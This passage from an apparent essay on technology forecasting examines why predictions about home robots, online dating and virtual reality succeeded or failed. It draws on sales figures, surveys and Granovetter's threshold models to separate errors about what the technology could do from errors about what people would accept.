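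It is hard to say whether this was a capability error or an acceptance error, because the companies disagreed at the time about what a robot was for. Joseph Engelberger, a pioneer of industrial robots, told The Christian Science Monitor that the industry would go nowhere until it made something useful, and that a useful robot needed an arm. Bushnell replied that "fun sells" and that the robot with the best jokes would win.

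The Gemini was a fair test of Bushnell's view. It found its way around the house, plugged itself in to recharge, obeyed spoken commands, sang and recited poetry. But Michael Fowler, one of its engineers, told Ohno that people scoffed when he listed these abilities, because they wanted a robot that could clean the house and wash dishes, clothes and windows. The company needed to sell 300 in its first year at $8,995 to break even, and cutting the price to $6,995 didn't help enough.

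Bushnell made an acceptance error because he overestimated how much people would pay for company and amusement. Cabet and Bosworth forecast a robot that did chores, which nobody could build, so theirs was a capability error. Bushnell's case is slightly less clear because a collector quoted by Ohno recalled that many TOPOs arrived broken, which would have put off buyers who did want a toy.

The forecasters of 1984 relied heavily on an analogy with personal computers, which they argued had also been expensive toys seven years earlier and had since become a huge industry. *Robots in the home* (Bell, 1985) described the robots then on sale as essentially personal computers on wheels. This weakened the analogy, because hobbyists could make a computer more useful by writing software for it, but no software could give a HERO robot a hand good enough to wash a glass.

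In *A Robot in Every Home* (*Scientific American*, January 2007), Bill Gates, then chairman of Microsoft, compared robotics to the computer business of the mid-1970s, with its incompatible parts and enthusiastic hobbyists. He argued that common software would help robotics take off as it had helped the PC. He gave no date of his own and admitted that nobody could be sure when, or even if, the industry would reach critical mass. But he cited South Korea's information ministry, which hoped to have a robot in every home by 2013, and a Japanese trade association, which predicted that personal robots would be a $50 billion business by 2025.

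South Korea missed its target of a robot in every home by a wide margin. Bill Gates's forecast in "A Robot in Every Home" was more careful than the title suggests, and he was right that most home robots would be specialised devices that looked nothing like people.

### Why housework is hard for machines

Industrial robots spread quickly in the 1980s, and Smithsonian Magazine's *My Robot Helper of Tomorrow* suggests that this led people to expect home robots soon. But engineers design a factory around its robots. Identical parts arrive in the same position every time, a fence keeps people out, and a technician is nearby when something jams.

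A home offers none of this. To clear a table, a robot has to pick out a mug it may never have seen before, partly hidden behind a cereal box. It has to choose where to grip the mug and squeeze hard enough to hold it without breaking it. Glass is difficult because it is transparent to cameras, and cloth is difficult because it has no fixed shape. People move the furniture, and children leave toys on the floor. Engelberger compared a robot's situation to smearing petroleum jelly on your glasses, tying one hand behind your back, putting a mitten on the other and picking up chopsticks.

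Home robots must also be safe around people. A robot strong enough to carry the shopping can also hurt someone, and one that walks on two legs can fall on a child. Makers can reduce the danger by using light, soft or weak parts, but a weak robot can do fewer chores. In 1984, The Christian Science Monitor asked who would be to blame if a robot broke a Ming vase or hit someone.

The hardest requirement may be reliability without supervision, because a robot saves no time if its owner has to stand and watch it. A robot that loads 40 items into a dishwasher and handles each one correctly 99 percent of the time will finish the load without a mistake only about two times in three. Over 300 loads a year, it will make about 120 mistakes, including some broken glasses. To get through 99 loads out of 100 without a mistake, it can fail on only about one item in 4,000. A demonstration needs only one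 good run, so an impressive video can appear many years before a product that people can leave alone in the kitchen.

### The robot vacuum

The Roomba, which the American company iRobot launched in 2002, avoided nearly all of these problems. One of iRobot's founders was Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who later published his own predictions about technology with dates attached. The Roomba was a low disc that bumped into furniture, turned and carried on. It had no hands, and it didn't need to recognise what it was picking up, because suction works on both crumbs and dust. It was too light to hurt anyone. If it missed a patch, it would probably cover it the next day. The first models couldn't track their own location, and Ohno notes that the Roomba gained a map of the home only in 2015, 30 years after the Gemini had one.

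By 2022 iRobot had sold more than 40 million home robots, almost all of them for cleaning floors. *The future(s) of unpaid work* (Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues, 2023) reported that household robots, mostly vacuums and mops, had become the most widely produced and sold robots in the world. Cheaper competitors, many of them Chinese, later took much of the market, and iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, although people kept buying robot vacuums from other companies.

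Millions of people have bought robot vacuums, which move around the home by themselves, so a general dislike of household robots can't explain the failures of the 1980s. But the Roomba is hardly a late success for the forecasts of 1984, which were for robots that could vacuum, wash windows and fetch things by 1990. Vacuuming arrived 12 years late, and owners still have to pick up toys before the robot can clean the floor.

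### Jibo and Kuri

In the 2010s several companies tried Bushnell's idea again with much better technology. Jibo was a talking tabletop robot designed by Cynthia Breazeal, a robotics researcher at MIT. It turned its head towards people, recognised faces, took photographs and told jokes. A crowdfunding campaign in 2014 offered it for $499 and raised more than $3 million, with delivery due at the end of 2015. Jibo reached customers in late 2017 at $899. The company collapsed the following year, and in 2019 the robots told their owners that their servers would soon shut down.

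Kuri was a small wheeled robot that followed people around and filmed family life. A start-up owned by the German engineering company Bosch announced it in January 2017 at $699, then stopped production in mid-2018 and refunded customers' deposits. Hardly any households received one, so Kuri is better evidence of Bosch's confidence in the market than of household demand.

Jibo is the better candidate for an acceptance error. It worked and nobody banned it, though it was two years late and could do less than the campaign had suggested. Price clearly mattered, because by 2017 Amazon was selling the Echo Dot, a small smart speaker, for about $50. It could also answer questions, play music and set timers, and it did some of these things better than Jibo. Smart speakers sold in the tens of millions, which suggests that people were willing to have a talking, listening device at home but saw little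 reason to pay 18 times as much for a robot with a face.

Jibo's price and usefulness are hard to separate. It might have sold well at $50, but nobody could have built it for that. If people would buy Jibo only far below its cost, a forecaster who assumed a low price made a cost error, and one who assumed $899 made an acceptance error. Jibo's backers expected to pay $499 and the company still couldn't find a large market, so both errors probably contributed.

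Some people want a robot for company. Jibo's closure upset owners who had grown attached to it. Sony's AIBO, a robot dog that the Computer History Museum lists at $2,000, sold roughly 150,000 units between 1999 and 2006, far more than all the 1980s home robots Ohno counted. Bushnell was right that such buyers exist, but there were too few of them to support the industry he predicted. Jibo's crowdfunding campaign, like early sales in the Bass model, gave little indication of how many more buyers there were.

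### How much housework could machines take over?

Between September 2020 and June 2021, Lehdonvirta and colleagues ran a Delphi survey of 65 AI experts in the UK and Japan. They asked what percentage of the time people now spend on each of 17 unpaid domestic tasks, from cooking to looking after an adult, could be automated in five and in ten years. During the survey, 57 of the experts revised at least some of their estimates.

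The average forecast was 27 percent within five years and 39 percent within ten. The ten-year figure was 44 percent for housework and 28 percent for care work. Grocery shopping was highest at 59 percent, and physical childcare was lowest at 21 percent. The definition of automation included any use of AI technology, so a better online supermarket would count, and the headline figure isn't a forecast about robots. Individual forecasters' averages across all tasks ranged from 9 to 72 percent.

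British experts expected 42 percent automation within ten years, compared with 36 percent among Japanese experts. Men were more optimistic than women in the UK but slightly less optimistic in Japan.

| Average estimate of time that could be automated | UK women | UK men | Japanese women | Japanese men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | 28% | 34% | 26% | 22% |
| Within 10 years | 38% | 46% | 38% | 35% |

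The experts weren't a random sample, and dividing 65 people into four groups made each group small. Lehdonvirta and colleagues also say that the British ten-year estimates were 33 percent higher than the Japanese ones, but their averages give a gap of about 17 percent. The 33 percent figure matches the five-year estimates.

The experts were told to consider only what would be technically feasible, but many did not. Most of the explanations for low estimates on care work concerned privacy, children's development or whether people would accept automated care. One expert called it "the very last thing society will ever accept". Japanese men partly justified their low estimates by saying that few households would pay for expensive automation. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that many of these men do little housework, whereas women who have combined a career with most of the housework may see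 more demand. This explanation is plausible, but the survey didn't test it.

The forecast was meant to be about capability, but it also included predictions about adoption, which makes it harder to score. If an expert's estimate for childcare turns out too low, we won't know whether the expert underestimated what the machines could do or how willing parents would be to use them.

In their five-year estimates, the experts expected that about a third of the time spent washing dishes and cleaning the house could be automated by 2025 or 2026, along with 31 percent of the time spent ironing and folding laundry. Robot vacuums may account for part of the predicted share of cleaning. The estimate for folding looks too optimistic, because no household machine that reliably folds laundry on its own was in common use by then.

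Even a capable machine may have a limited market. Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that only 25 percent of Japanese households had a dishwasher in 2014, compared with 41 percent of British households in 2011, although Japanese families had adopted refrigerators and washing machines as quickly as British families. Small kitchens may be one reason. Another may be who decides what to buy, since dishwasher ownership in Japan rises with women's income but not with men's.

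### Humanoid robots in 2026

The first serious attempt to sell households a general-purpose humanoid is NEO, from the Norwegian-American company 1X. It is about as tall as an adult, weighs about 30 kilograms, and has a soft body and joints pulled by tendons. *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (Mielnik, 2026) reported in July that NEO would reach American homes in late 2026. Customers pay a $200 deposit and then either $20,000 or $499 a month, so after 40 months a subscriber has spent about as much as a buyer.

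By then 1X had solved some of the hardware problems that defeated the companies of the 1980s. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) describes water-resistant hands that sense touch and control their grip, but adds that 1X's robot, NEO, still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores. Remote operators control NEO for tasks it can't do on its own. When Joanna Stern of *The Wall Street Journal* tried NEO in October 2025, a 1X employee in a virtual-reality headset controlled everything she saw it do. Putting three items in a dishwasher took about five minutes. *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, still described NEO as controlled by an operator in a headset.

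A forecast that a humanoid home robot would be on sale for $20,000 by 2026 was right, but a forecast that it would do the housework by itself by then was wrong. The need for a human operator also adds to 1X's costs. At an assumed wage of $15 an hour, a $499 monthly subscription would pay for about 33 hours of an operator's time, with nothing left over for the robot. 1X can afford to offer the service at that price only if the robots need operators for a small part of the work, or if they soon learn enough from the operators to work without them.

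Deposits are weak evidence of how many people will keep a NEO. The $200 deposit is only 1 percent of the price. In early October 2026, *1X NEO Review (2026)* (Mchunu, 2026) still described the robot as available for pre-order. Deliveries to American homes were not due until late in the year, so there was no long record of how households used it. TIME's *1X Neo* (2026) named it one of the year's best inventions, an honour the magazine also gave Jibo in 2017.

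Mielnik mentions doubts about privacy, since the operator sees inside the customer's home. 1X has said that owners will choose when an operator may connect and can put rooms off limits, and that software can blur people in the picture. The closest evidence on whether these measures will satisfy people comes from robot vacuums. Many now have cameras, and people buy them. But in 2022 *MIT Technology Review* reported that pictures taken by test versions of a Roomba, including one of a woman on the toilet, had ended up on social media after iRobot sent them to contractors for labelling. The households had agreed to be recorded, but presumably not to have the pictures posted online.

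People who accept a camera on a vacuum may still object to a stranger who can watch live and open their cupboards through a robot. But families who employ a cleaner already let someone open their cupboards, though they may trust a company's operator less or more than a person they have met. NEO's first customers can't show how widely operators will be accepted, because people who object to an operator won't have ordered the robot. Subscription cancellations will be better evidence than orders, especially if 1X records whether customers left because of the operator, the price or the quality of the work.

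## Online dating

Online dating means using a website or phone app to find a romantic partner, usually among strangers. Its history is close to the opposite of the home robot's. Students could program a computer to match people in 1965, but for the next forty years it was unclear whether many people would want to meet that way or admit to doing so.

### Computer matching before the web

In the spring of 1965, two Harvard students, Jeff Tarr and Vaughan Morrill, were complaining about blind dates and decided that a computer could do better, according to the Harvard engineering school's *Alumni Profile*. Customers of their service, Operation Match, paid $3 and filled in a questionnaire, and the computer looked for people whose answers suited theirs. Tarr recalled in KSJD's *Operation Match* (2025) that his main goal was to meet women. He paid a student $100 to write the program and rented time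 on a room-sized IBM machine, American Heritage reports. The computer time was expensive, but it made the service look credible. Tarr likes to call Operation Match a fad, according to *Operation Match* by Pentagram, the design firm behind a book about the service.

The web let people look through hundreds of others, write to one and get a reply that evening, which postal dating services couldn't offer. Match.com started in 1993, and the first popular graphical browsers followed in 1994 and 1995. Smartphones then let people search anywhere and see who was nearby. Grindr, an app for gay men, offered this from 2009, and Tinder followed in 2012. As with video calls, these improvements came with devices that people had bought for other reasons. The matching itself may not have improved much. *Disintermediating your friends* (Rosenfeld, Thomas and Hausen, 2019) lists better matching software as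 a possible advantage of dating sites, but adds that there are reasons to doubt the companies' scientific claims for it.

### What people expected

Explicit, dated forecasts that online dating would fail are hard to find. Sceptics in the 1990s mostly wrote warnings, several of which are collected in *Online Dating* (Madden and Lenhart, 2006), a Pew Research Center survey report. In 1995 the *St. Petersburg Times* warned readers that the woman flirting with them in a chat room might be a man. In 1996 the advice columnist Ann Landers printed a reader's tips for spotting predators. Neither included a forecast of how many people would date online. In September 2004, *Internet dating*, an article in The Seattle Times, suggested that the practice "might have become just another bad fad" if everyone hadn't heard of a couple who met that way. By then Americans were spending about $450 million a year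 on it.

The optimists were more willing to give dates. Rufus Griscom predicted in *Wired* in 2002 that in twenty years, looking for love without looking online would seem "silly, akin to skipping the card catalog," a passage reprinted in Adweek's *How Will Facebook Connect Affect Online Dating?* (2009). Griscom had a commercial interest in being right. Techdirt's *Why Are Online Personals Sites So Hot?* (2002) pointed out that he had founded the online magazine Nerve.com and then a company that ran personal ads for other websites. The Techdirt blogger still disliked the idea of online dating and preferred to find books by wandering through the library.

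The research firm Jupiter expected the number of Americans using online personal ads to grow from 15 million in 2002 to 24 million by 2007, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Internet, Internet, Make Me a Match, Singles Say*. That is only about 10 percent a year, while the industry's American revenue rose from about $40 million in 2001 to $470 million in 2004. The forecast is almost impossible to score because nobody agreed on what counted as a user. In 2003 the web-tracking company comScore counted 45 million Americans visiting dating sites in a single month, but in late 2005 Madden and Lenhart estimated that only 16 million had ever visited one. Andrea Orr, who had written a book on online dating, made the safer prediction in The Washington Times (2004) that online dating would be "even more mainstream" in two years.

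Opinion surveys are the best substitute for a record of what everyone else expected, although an opinion about online daters isn't a forecast. Madden and Lenhart used telephone interviews from late 2005 with 3,215 adults, 2,252 of whom used the internet. The internet users split evenly, 44 percent to 44 percent, on whether online dating was a good way to meet people. Two-thirds thought it was dangerous because it put personal information online, and 57 percent thought many users lied about being married. Only 29 percent agreed that people who used it were desperate, while 61 percent disagreed.

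A forecaster who read these figures might well have expected online dating to remain a minority pursuit, even though by 2005 only a minority of internet users attached a stigma to it. Many more worried about safety and dishonesty.

### How couples meet now

Rosenfeld and colleagues combined two national surveys of American adults, from 2009 and 2017. They asked people to write the story of how they met their partner, then sorted 5,492 answers about heterosexual couples into categories. A second coder re-read 569 of the 2009 stories and agreed almost perfectly with the original coders on which couples had met online. The table shows how the answers changed with the year couples met. A couple can appear in more than one row.

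| How heterosexual couples met | Met in 1995 | Met in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Online | 2% | 39% |
| In a bar or restaurant | 19% | 27% |
| Through friends | 33% | 20% |
| Through or as co-workers | 19% | 11% |
| Through family | 15% | 7% |
| At primary or secondary school | 10% | 5% |
| In college | 9% | 4% |
| In church | 7% | 4% |
| Through or as neighbours | 8% | 3% |

Meeting online overtook meeting through friends in about 2013. The recent rise in couples who reported meeting in bars and restaurants came entirely from those who had first found each other online. Among same-sex couples, about 65 percent of those who met in 2017 met online, a share that had changed little since 2009. Gay men and lesbians have fewer potential partners around them, so they had more to gain from the larger pool online and adopted online dating early.

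These figures have weaknesses. Only 11 to 13 percent of the people originally approached joined the panel and completed the survey. People who agree to answer questions online may be more comfortable dating online, though the survey company gave internet access to panel members who lacked it. The 2009 survey missed couples who had already split up, but follow-up surveys found that how couples met didn't affect whether they broke up.

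The 2009 survey alone would have misled a forecaster. It showed the share of couples meeting online rising from nothing to about 22 percent, then staying flat from 2005. An S-curve fitted to those data would have put the ceiling near 22 percent, the kind of underestimate that Van den Bulte and Lilien described. Then smartphones spread, and phone apps accounted for at least half of the growth in meeting online between 2010 and 2017.

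Pew's surveys of use show a similar pause. In 2005, about 8 percent of all adults, or 11 percent of internet users, had visited a dating site. In 2013, still only about 10 percent of adults had used one. That share rose to 15 percent in 2015 and 30 percent in 2019, according to The Star's *Looking for love online?* (2023), and was still 30 percent in July 2022.

Pew Research Center's *Key findings about online dating in the U.S.* (2023) also shows that online dating was less widespread than the 39 percent figure suggests. Only one in ten partnered adults had met their partner through a dating site or app. Most partnered adults had met before such services were common, but even among those under 30, only one in five had met that way. Part of the gap probably arises because Rosenfeld and colleagues also counted couples who met on social networks such as Facebook.

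Griscom was therefore right that online dating would become normal, but he overestimated how widespread it would be. Twenty years after his forecast, 52 percent of never-married adults had tried it. The other 48 percent had not, so looking for love offline was still not silly.

Anyone who expected online dating to remain a last resort made an acceptance error. The service worked, it was cheap and no law stood in the way, but stigma made it less attractive. Stigma is a little like a permission problem, since it comes from other people's disapproval, but friends who disapprove of a dating site can't stop anyone from joining it the way a regulator could.

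### How a stigma can collapse

Public opinion of online dating improved before its use grew much. Pew Research Center found that between 2005 and 2013, the share of internet users who called online dating a good way to meet people rose from 44 to 59 percent, and the share who called its users desperate fell from 29 to 21 percent. Use barely grew during those eight years, then tripled in the next six. In 2019, Michael Rosenfeld told Stanford News that the stigma "seems to have worn off".

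The sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) helps explain how behaviour can stay the same for years and then change quickly. It covers choices whose benefits or drawbacks for each person depend on how many others have made the same choice. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person does. Granovetter wrote mostly about riots, but he also applied the idea to strikes and the spread of inventions.

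Suppose 100 single people all know each other, and each will join a dating site once a certain number of the others have. That number, their threshold, is 0 for the first person, 1 for the second, 2 for the third, and so on up to 99. The first person joins, which is enough for the second to join, and those two are enough for the third. This continues until all 100 have joined.

If one person's threshold were 2 instead of 1, the first person would still join, but nobody would be willing to be second. Two people would be waiting for a second user and everyone else for more, so adoption would stop at one person out of 100. The two groups are almost identical, but an observer would probably conclude that the first group loved online dating and that all but one person in the second looked down on it.

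Polling everyone beforehand would not have predicted this. In each group, one person would say they would join today, when nobody else has, and all 100 would say they would join once everyone else had. The average threshold is also nearly the same, at 49.50 in the first group and 49.51 in the second. Pew's question about desperation is even less useful to a forecaster because it is about people's opinions of online daters, and someone who thinks well of them may still wait for ten friends to join first.

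The same problem arises when thresholds are less neatly arranged than in this artificial example. If a share r of the group has joined, the share at the next step is F(r), the proportion of people whose thresholds are r or lower. Adoption stops when F(r) = r. Granovetter tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25 percent. About 6 percent of people join when the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the thresholds vary, is just under 12.2 percentage points, but nearly everyone joins when it is just over 12.2. A survey of 1,000 people who all knew and reported their exact thresholds would measure the standard deviation only to within about half a point either way, so it couldn't be used to distinguish these two cases.

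Chance matters as well. Suppose that thresholds in a large city are spread evenly from 0 to 99 percent and that groups of 100 form at random. About half of these groups would have one user or none, because they happen to have nobody willing to go first or nobody willing to go second. Online dating could therefore have been ordinary in one circle of friends and embarrassing in another, even if people's general attitudes were the same in both.

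Secrecy can also hold adoption back. Couples who met online once felt they had to make up another story about how they met, according to The Durango Herald. Suppose the person with threshold 1 in the original group of 100 joins secretly. The next person needs to see two users before joining but sees only one, so adoption stops at two. If the secret user later tells the others, the remaining 98 join one after another, though nobody's opinion has changed. Sociologists call this kind of mistake about what other people do or think pluralistic ignorance.

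Madden and Lenhart reprint a 2003 letter to *The New York Times* that describes online dating spreading from friend to friend. A man found his fiancée on Nerve.com, which persuaded a friend to try the site. She persuaded the letter's writer, who met a man there and was about to marry him. The writer had also just run into another friend who had met a boyfriend online. By late 2005, 31 percent of American adults knew someone who had used a dating site, and 15 percent knew someone who had found a long-term partner online.

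None of this proves that thresholds caused the jump in use after 2013. Phone apps arrived at about the same time and made online dating much easier. A dating site also has a strong network effect, because each new member gives the others more choice. It therefore needs a critical mass of users even where nobody is embarrassed to join. Thresholds and network effects both predict slow growth followed by fast growth. Separating them would require knowing whether people joined because their friends had or because there were more strangers to meet.

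Measuring thresholds in advance is hard but may be possible. Granovetter describes a 1977 study by David Dozier, who had records of when women in 23 Korean villages first used family planning. Dozier used 18 villages to work out how women's thresholds depended on their characteristics, then predicted adoption in the other five. When those characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, the predictions were worse than ordinary statistical ones. Above one half, the predictions became far better, and many were nearly perfect. But some of the characteristics could only have been measured after the women had decided, so a forecaster couldn't have used them.

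### Why nobody could have named Tinder

Online dating has only one history, so we can't see how it would have gone if a few early users had behaved differently. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts studied something simpler, whose history they could run several times. On their website, 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 unknown songs, rate them and download the ones they liked.

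Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero. The worlds had the same songs and, on average, the same kinds of listeners, so any differences between them beyond sampling noise had to come from people influencing one another.

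In all eight worlds, success was more unequal than among people who chose independently, and the winners differed from world to world. The best songs, judged by the independent group's choices, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. When a second experiment listed songs by popularity instead of in a random grid, success became more unequal and harder to predict. Salganik and colleagues concluded that forecasters face a limit here that no amount of skill or market research can remove.

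Coco Krumme and colleagues at MIT later reanalysed the data and found a measure of quality that was consistent across all the worlds. According to MIT News, they argued that the website's layout may have caused as much of the unpredictability as social influence did. This is a fair objection, particularly to the second experiment, where a song at the top of the list was also the easiest to find. It only partly reassures forecasters, because real shops and apps also put popular things at the top.

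Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, where products are advertised and people talk to each other. But downloading a free song is a much smaller decision than joining a dating site, and it carries no risk of embarrassment. The experiment is better evidence about which product wins than about whether people take up a whole category. A careful forecaster in 2002 could have seen that online dating had room to grow, since it offered single people a much larger choice of partners, but nobody could have known that the most widely used service in 2022, tried by 46 percent of American online daters, would be one founded in 2012.

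### Can wide adoption reverse?

Match Group, which owns Tinder, Hinge and Match.com, has been losing paying customers. StockStory's *Match Group’s (NASDAQ:MTCH) Q3 2026 earnings results* (2026) reports that it had 13.8 million in the third quarter of 2026, down 727,000, or 5 percent, from a year earlier. The number had fallen at about the same rate the year before, from roughly 15.2 million in 2024. Revenue fell by 2.5 percent. The decline was uneven, though. In August, trend.at's *Match-Aktie nach Umsatzprognose unter Druck* (2026) reported signs that Tinder was stabilising and Hinge was still growing.

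The number of paying customers is a poor measure of how many people date online. By 2022, only 35 percent of American users had ever paid, including 22 percent of those under 30. Match Group's revenue per paying customer rose by 3 percent in the latest year, so some people may have stopped paying because of the price but kept using the free version.

Pew's main measure, the share of people who have *ever* used a dating site or app, can hardly fall, because people who quit still count. It would have stayed near 30 percent even if many users had left. The share who had used one in the past year, 9 percent in 2022, is a better measure of whether people are leaving.

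Many users are unhappy. In 2005, 52 percent described their experience as positive and 29 percent as negative, compared with 53 and 46 percent in 2022. The rise in negative answers may only reflect Pew pushing people harder to choose a side, since 19 percent gave a mixed answer or none in 2005 and almost nobody did in 2022. Other findings are clearer warning signs. The share of adults who considered online dating safe fell from 53 to 48 percent between 2019 and 2022, and about half of users thought they had come across a scammer. Adults under 30, the heaviest users, were almost evenly split on whether online dating had made it easier or harder to find a long-term partner.

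In principle, a cascade can also run backwards, which Granovetter calls a reverse bandwagon. Suppose each of the 100 people who joined will stay only while the number of other users is at least their threshold. If the person with threshold 50 has a terrible date and leaves for good, the person with threshold 99 sees only 98 others and leaves too. The person with threshold 98 then sees 97 others and leaves, and the departures continue until 50 people remain. If the person with threshold 0 quits first, everyone eventually leaves.

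Dating services are more exposed than most products to a fall in new users, because their successful customers leave. If fewer single people join, the remaining users have less choice and more reason to go. But users who quit while still single need another way to meet someone, and the older ways have become less common. Friends introduced a third of the couples who met in 1995 but only a fifth of those who met in 2017. Some people who quit one app will also join another.

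Match Group's loss of paying customers so far looks gradual, not like a cascade. At the recent rate of about 5 percent a year, the company would take about 14 years to lose half of them.

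## Virtual reality

A virtual-reality (VR) headset puts a screen in front of each eye and redraws the picture as the wearer's head moves, so the wearer seems to be inside the scene. Augmented reality (AR) adds images to a view of the real world, and mixed-reality headsets do both. Tens of millions of people have bought a VR headset, whereas hardly anyone had a Picturephone, but many of those buyers stopped using their headsets. VR forecasts were therefore wrong about how much people would use the headsets as well as how many would sell.

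### Forecasts from the 1990s

In the Japanese government's 1992 survey, experts predicted that a computer network letting distant members of the public share a virtual space would be in practical use by 2005. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) lists this among the forecasts that later panels judged fully or partly realised. The panels didn't check the dates, but Second Life, a shared three-dimensional world that people explore as animated figures, opened in 2003, two years before the predicted date. However, the survey had specified "artificial reality", and people used Second Life on ordinary monitors. If the experts had headsets in mind, they were right about the network but not the display. The forecast covered only capability, because the experts didn't estimate how many people would join.

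In late 1994, Nintendo forecast that it would sell 3 million Virtual Boys in Japan by March 1996. It sold about 770,000 worldwide and dropped the product within a year of its release. The Virtual Boy was a tabletop viewer that cost about $180 and showed games in red and black. It couldn't track the player's head movements, and it gave some players headaches. Because it fell so far short of VR, its failure is weak evidence about demand for VR.

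In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast that by 2019 people would routinely use three-dimensional displays in glasses and contact lenses to communicate with each other and with computers. In 2005 he told an audience that by 2010 devices would write images directly onto the retina, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*. Neither happened on time. In 2019 Microsoft's HoloLens 2, an augmented-reality headset, cost $3,500 and sold mainly to companies, and nobody sold a contact lens with a display. Because Kurzweil was wrong about technical capability, we can't tell whether he also misjudged people's willingness to use the devices.

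Kurzweil had also predicted displays in eyeglasses for 2009. He defended that forecast by pointing out that some such systems existed and that he had never said they would be common. He can't defend the 2019 forecast that way, because he wrote that people would use the displays routinely.

### Forecasts after 2014

The second wave began in 2014, when Facebook agreed to buy Oculus, a start-up that made headsets, for $2 billion. Two years later, Goldman Sachs' *The Real Deal with Virtual and Augmented Reality* (2016) forecast a market of $80 billion by 2025, about the size of the market for desktop computers. The full report gave three scenarios for 2025:

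| Scenario | Hardware | Software | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed uptake | $15 billion | $8 billion | $23 billion |
| Base case | $45 billion | $35 billion | $80 billion |
| Accelerated uptake | $110 billion | $72 billion | $182 billion |

In its base case, Goldman Sachs forecast that companies would ship 125 million headsets a year by 2025 and that 216 million people would use them for games. It considered this cautious because it assumed much slower growth than smartphones or tablets had achieved. But both of those products had succeeded, so even slower growth modeled on theirs produced a huge market.

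Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said in October 2017 that he wanted "a billion people in virtual reality". UploadVR's *OC4* noted that he set no deadline and didn't say whether he meant a billion headsets. Without a deadline, nobody can judge whether the goal was missed. He came closer to a forecast in Meta's *Founder's Letter, 2021* (2021), which announced the company's new name. He hoped that "the metaverse", an internet that people would feel they were inside, would reach a billion people within a decade, or by 2031, including those who joined from phones and ordinary computers.

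The research firm Gartner (2022) predicted that 25 percent of people, or about 2 billion, would spend at least an hour a day in the metaverse by 2026. The forecast covered any device, including tablets. Headsets alone could not have reached that number, because companies shipped only about 11 million in 2021, the best year so far, and ten such years would equip about one in eighteen of those people. Roblox, one of the largest online game worlds, had about 150 million daily users in late 2025, or about a fourteenth of the forecast.

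Gartner's forecast was wrong by its own definition. Gartner wrote in 2022 that people played, shopped and studied online in separate environments, and that these activities would eventually move into a single one, which hasn't happened. Counting everyone who does any of these things online would easily give 2 billion people, but by that count the forecast may already have been true when Gartner published it.

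The consulting firm McKinsey (2022) estimated that by 2030 the metaverse could generate up to $5 trillion in value, more than half of it from e-commerce, and host more than 50 percent of live events. "Up to" and "could" make these estimates almost impossible to refute, since any smaller figure is consistent with them. As evidence of momentum, McKinsey cited more than $120 billion of investment in the first months of 2022. Microsoft's planned purchase of Activision Blizzard, which makes games for consoles, computers and phones, accounted for $69 billion of that.

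### Sales and losses

Cyprus Mail's *Meta and Google push industry towards XR glasses* (2026) reports that the research firm Omdia expects companies to ship 6.2 million headsets and display glasses in 2026, 12 percent fewer than in 2025. That implies shipments of about 7 million in 2025, an eighteenth of Goldman's base case. At the average price Goldman assumed, those devices would have brought in about $2.5 billion, a sixth of the hardware revenue in its most pessimistic scenario.

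Unit sales have hardly grown since the second wave began. As Tracy reported in *The Daily Dot*, companies shipped 6.3 million VR devices in 2016, well below estimates. ICT Business' *XR Headwear Market Set for Growth from 2027* gives Omdia figures for standalone and tethered headsets that imply about 6.3 million in 2025. Most of the 2016 devices were cheap holders for a phone, so spending on headsets has risen. But at this rate, reaching a billion VR users would take about 160 years, even if nobody ever stopped using a headset.

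Market researchers have had trouble forecasting even one year ahead. In 2025 the research firm IDC predicted that headset shipments would rise by 87 percent in 2026 and pass the 2021 peak, according to TelecomLead's *AR/VR headset market faces 2025 decline before strong rebound in 2026*. IDC's *Display Glasses Carry the Market as Headset Demand Cools*, which covers the second quarter of 2026, forecast growth of 9.5 percent for the year and 78.6 percent in 2027, moving the expected boom back a year. IDC's forecast of the average growth rate over the next four years barely changed, from 38.6 to 38.4 percent. Omdia, which counts the market somewhat differently, expects growth of only 4.8 percent in 2027.

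Meta has sold most of the headsets and spent heavily to do so. Its Reality Labs division, which makes headsets and smart glasses, took in $443 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $4.13 billion, according to Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026). Meta expects the division to lose $18 to $19 billion over the whole year. TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026) put its cumulative losses near $88 billion before the third quarter. These losses include spending on smart glasses and long-term research as well as VR.

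Apple's Vision Pro, launched in February 2024 at $3,499, had much sharper screens than Meta's Quest headsets. By the second quarter of 2026, Apple had 2.6 percent of mixed-reality shipments. Herrera (2026), in *Meta announces new lightweight virtual reality glasses to one-up Apple's Vision Pro*, attributes the failure partly to the headset's size, weight and price. The Vision Pro shows that an excellent picture isn't enough to sell an expensive, heavy headset, but it leaves open how many people would want a cheap, light one with the same picture.

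### What improved

Most of the obstacles that engineers worried about in 2014 have shrunk. The first Oculus headset for consumers, the Rift, came out in 2016 at $599 and needed a powerful computer, which brought the total to about $1,500. A cable connected the headset to the computer, and a sensor on the desk tracked its position. The Quest 3, released in 2023 at $499, had about three and a half times as many pixels, needed no cable or separate computer, and tracked its position with its own cameras. A simpler model, the Quest 3S, cost $299.

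Goldman's forecast of $45 billion from 125 million headsets implied an average price of $360, which falls between the prices of the two Quests on sale in 2025, so Goldman did not misjudge the cost. Ubrani and Llamas (2026) report in *XR Market Grew 44.4% in 2025 as Smart Glasses Redefine the Category* that Quest shipments fell by 42.3 percent in 2025, which they blame on supply problems and weak demand among people who don't play games. Meta did not raise prices until April 2026, when memory chips had become more expensive, and the increase probably hurt sales that year.

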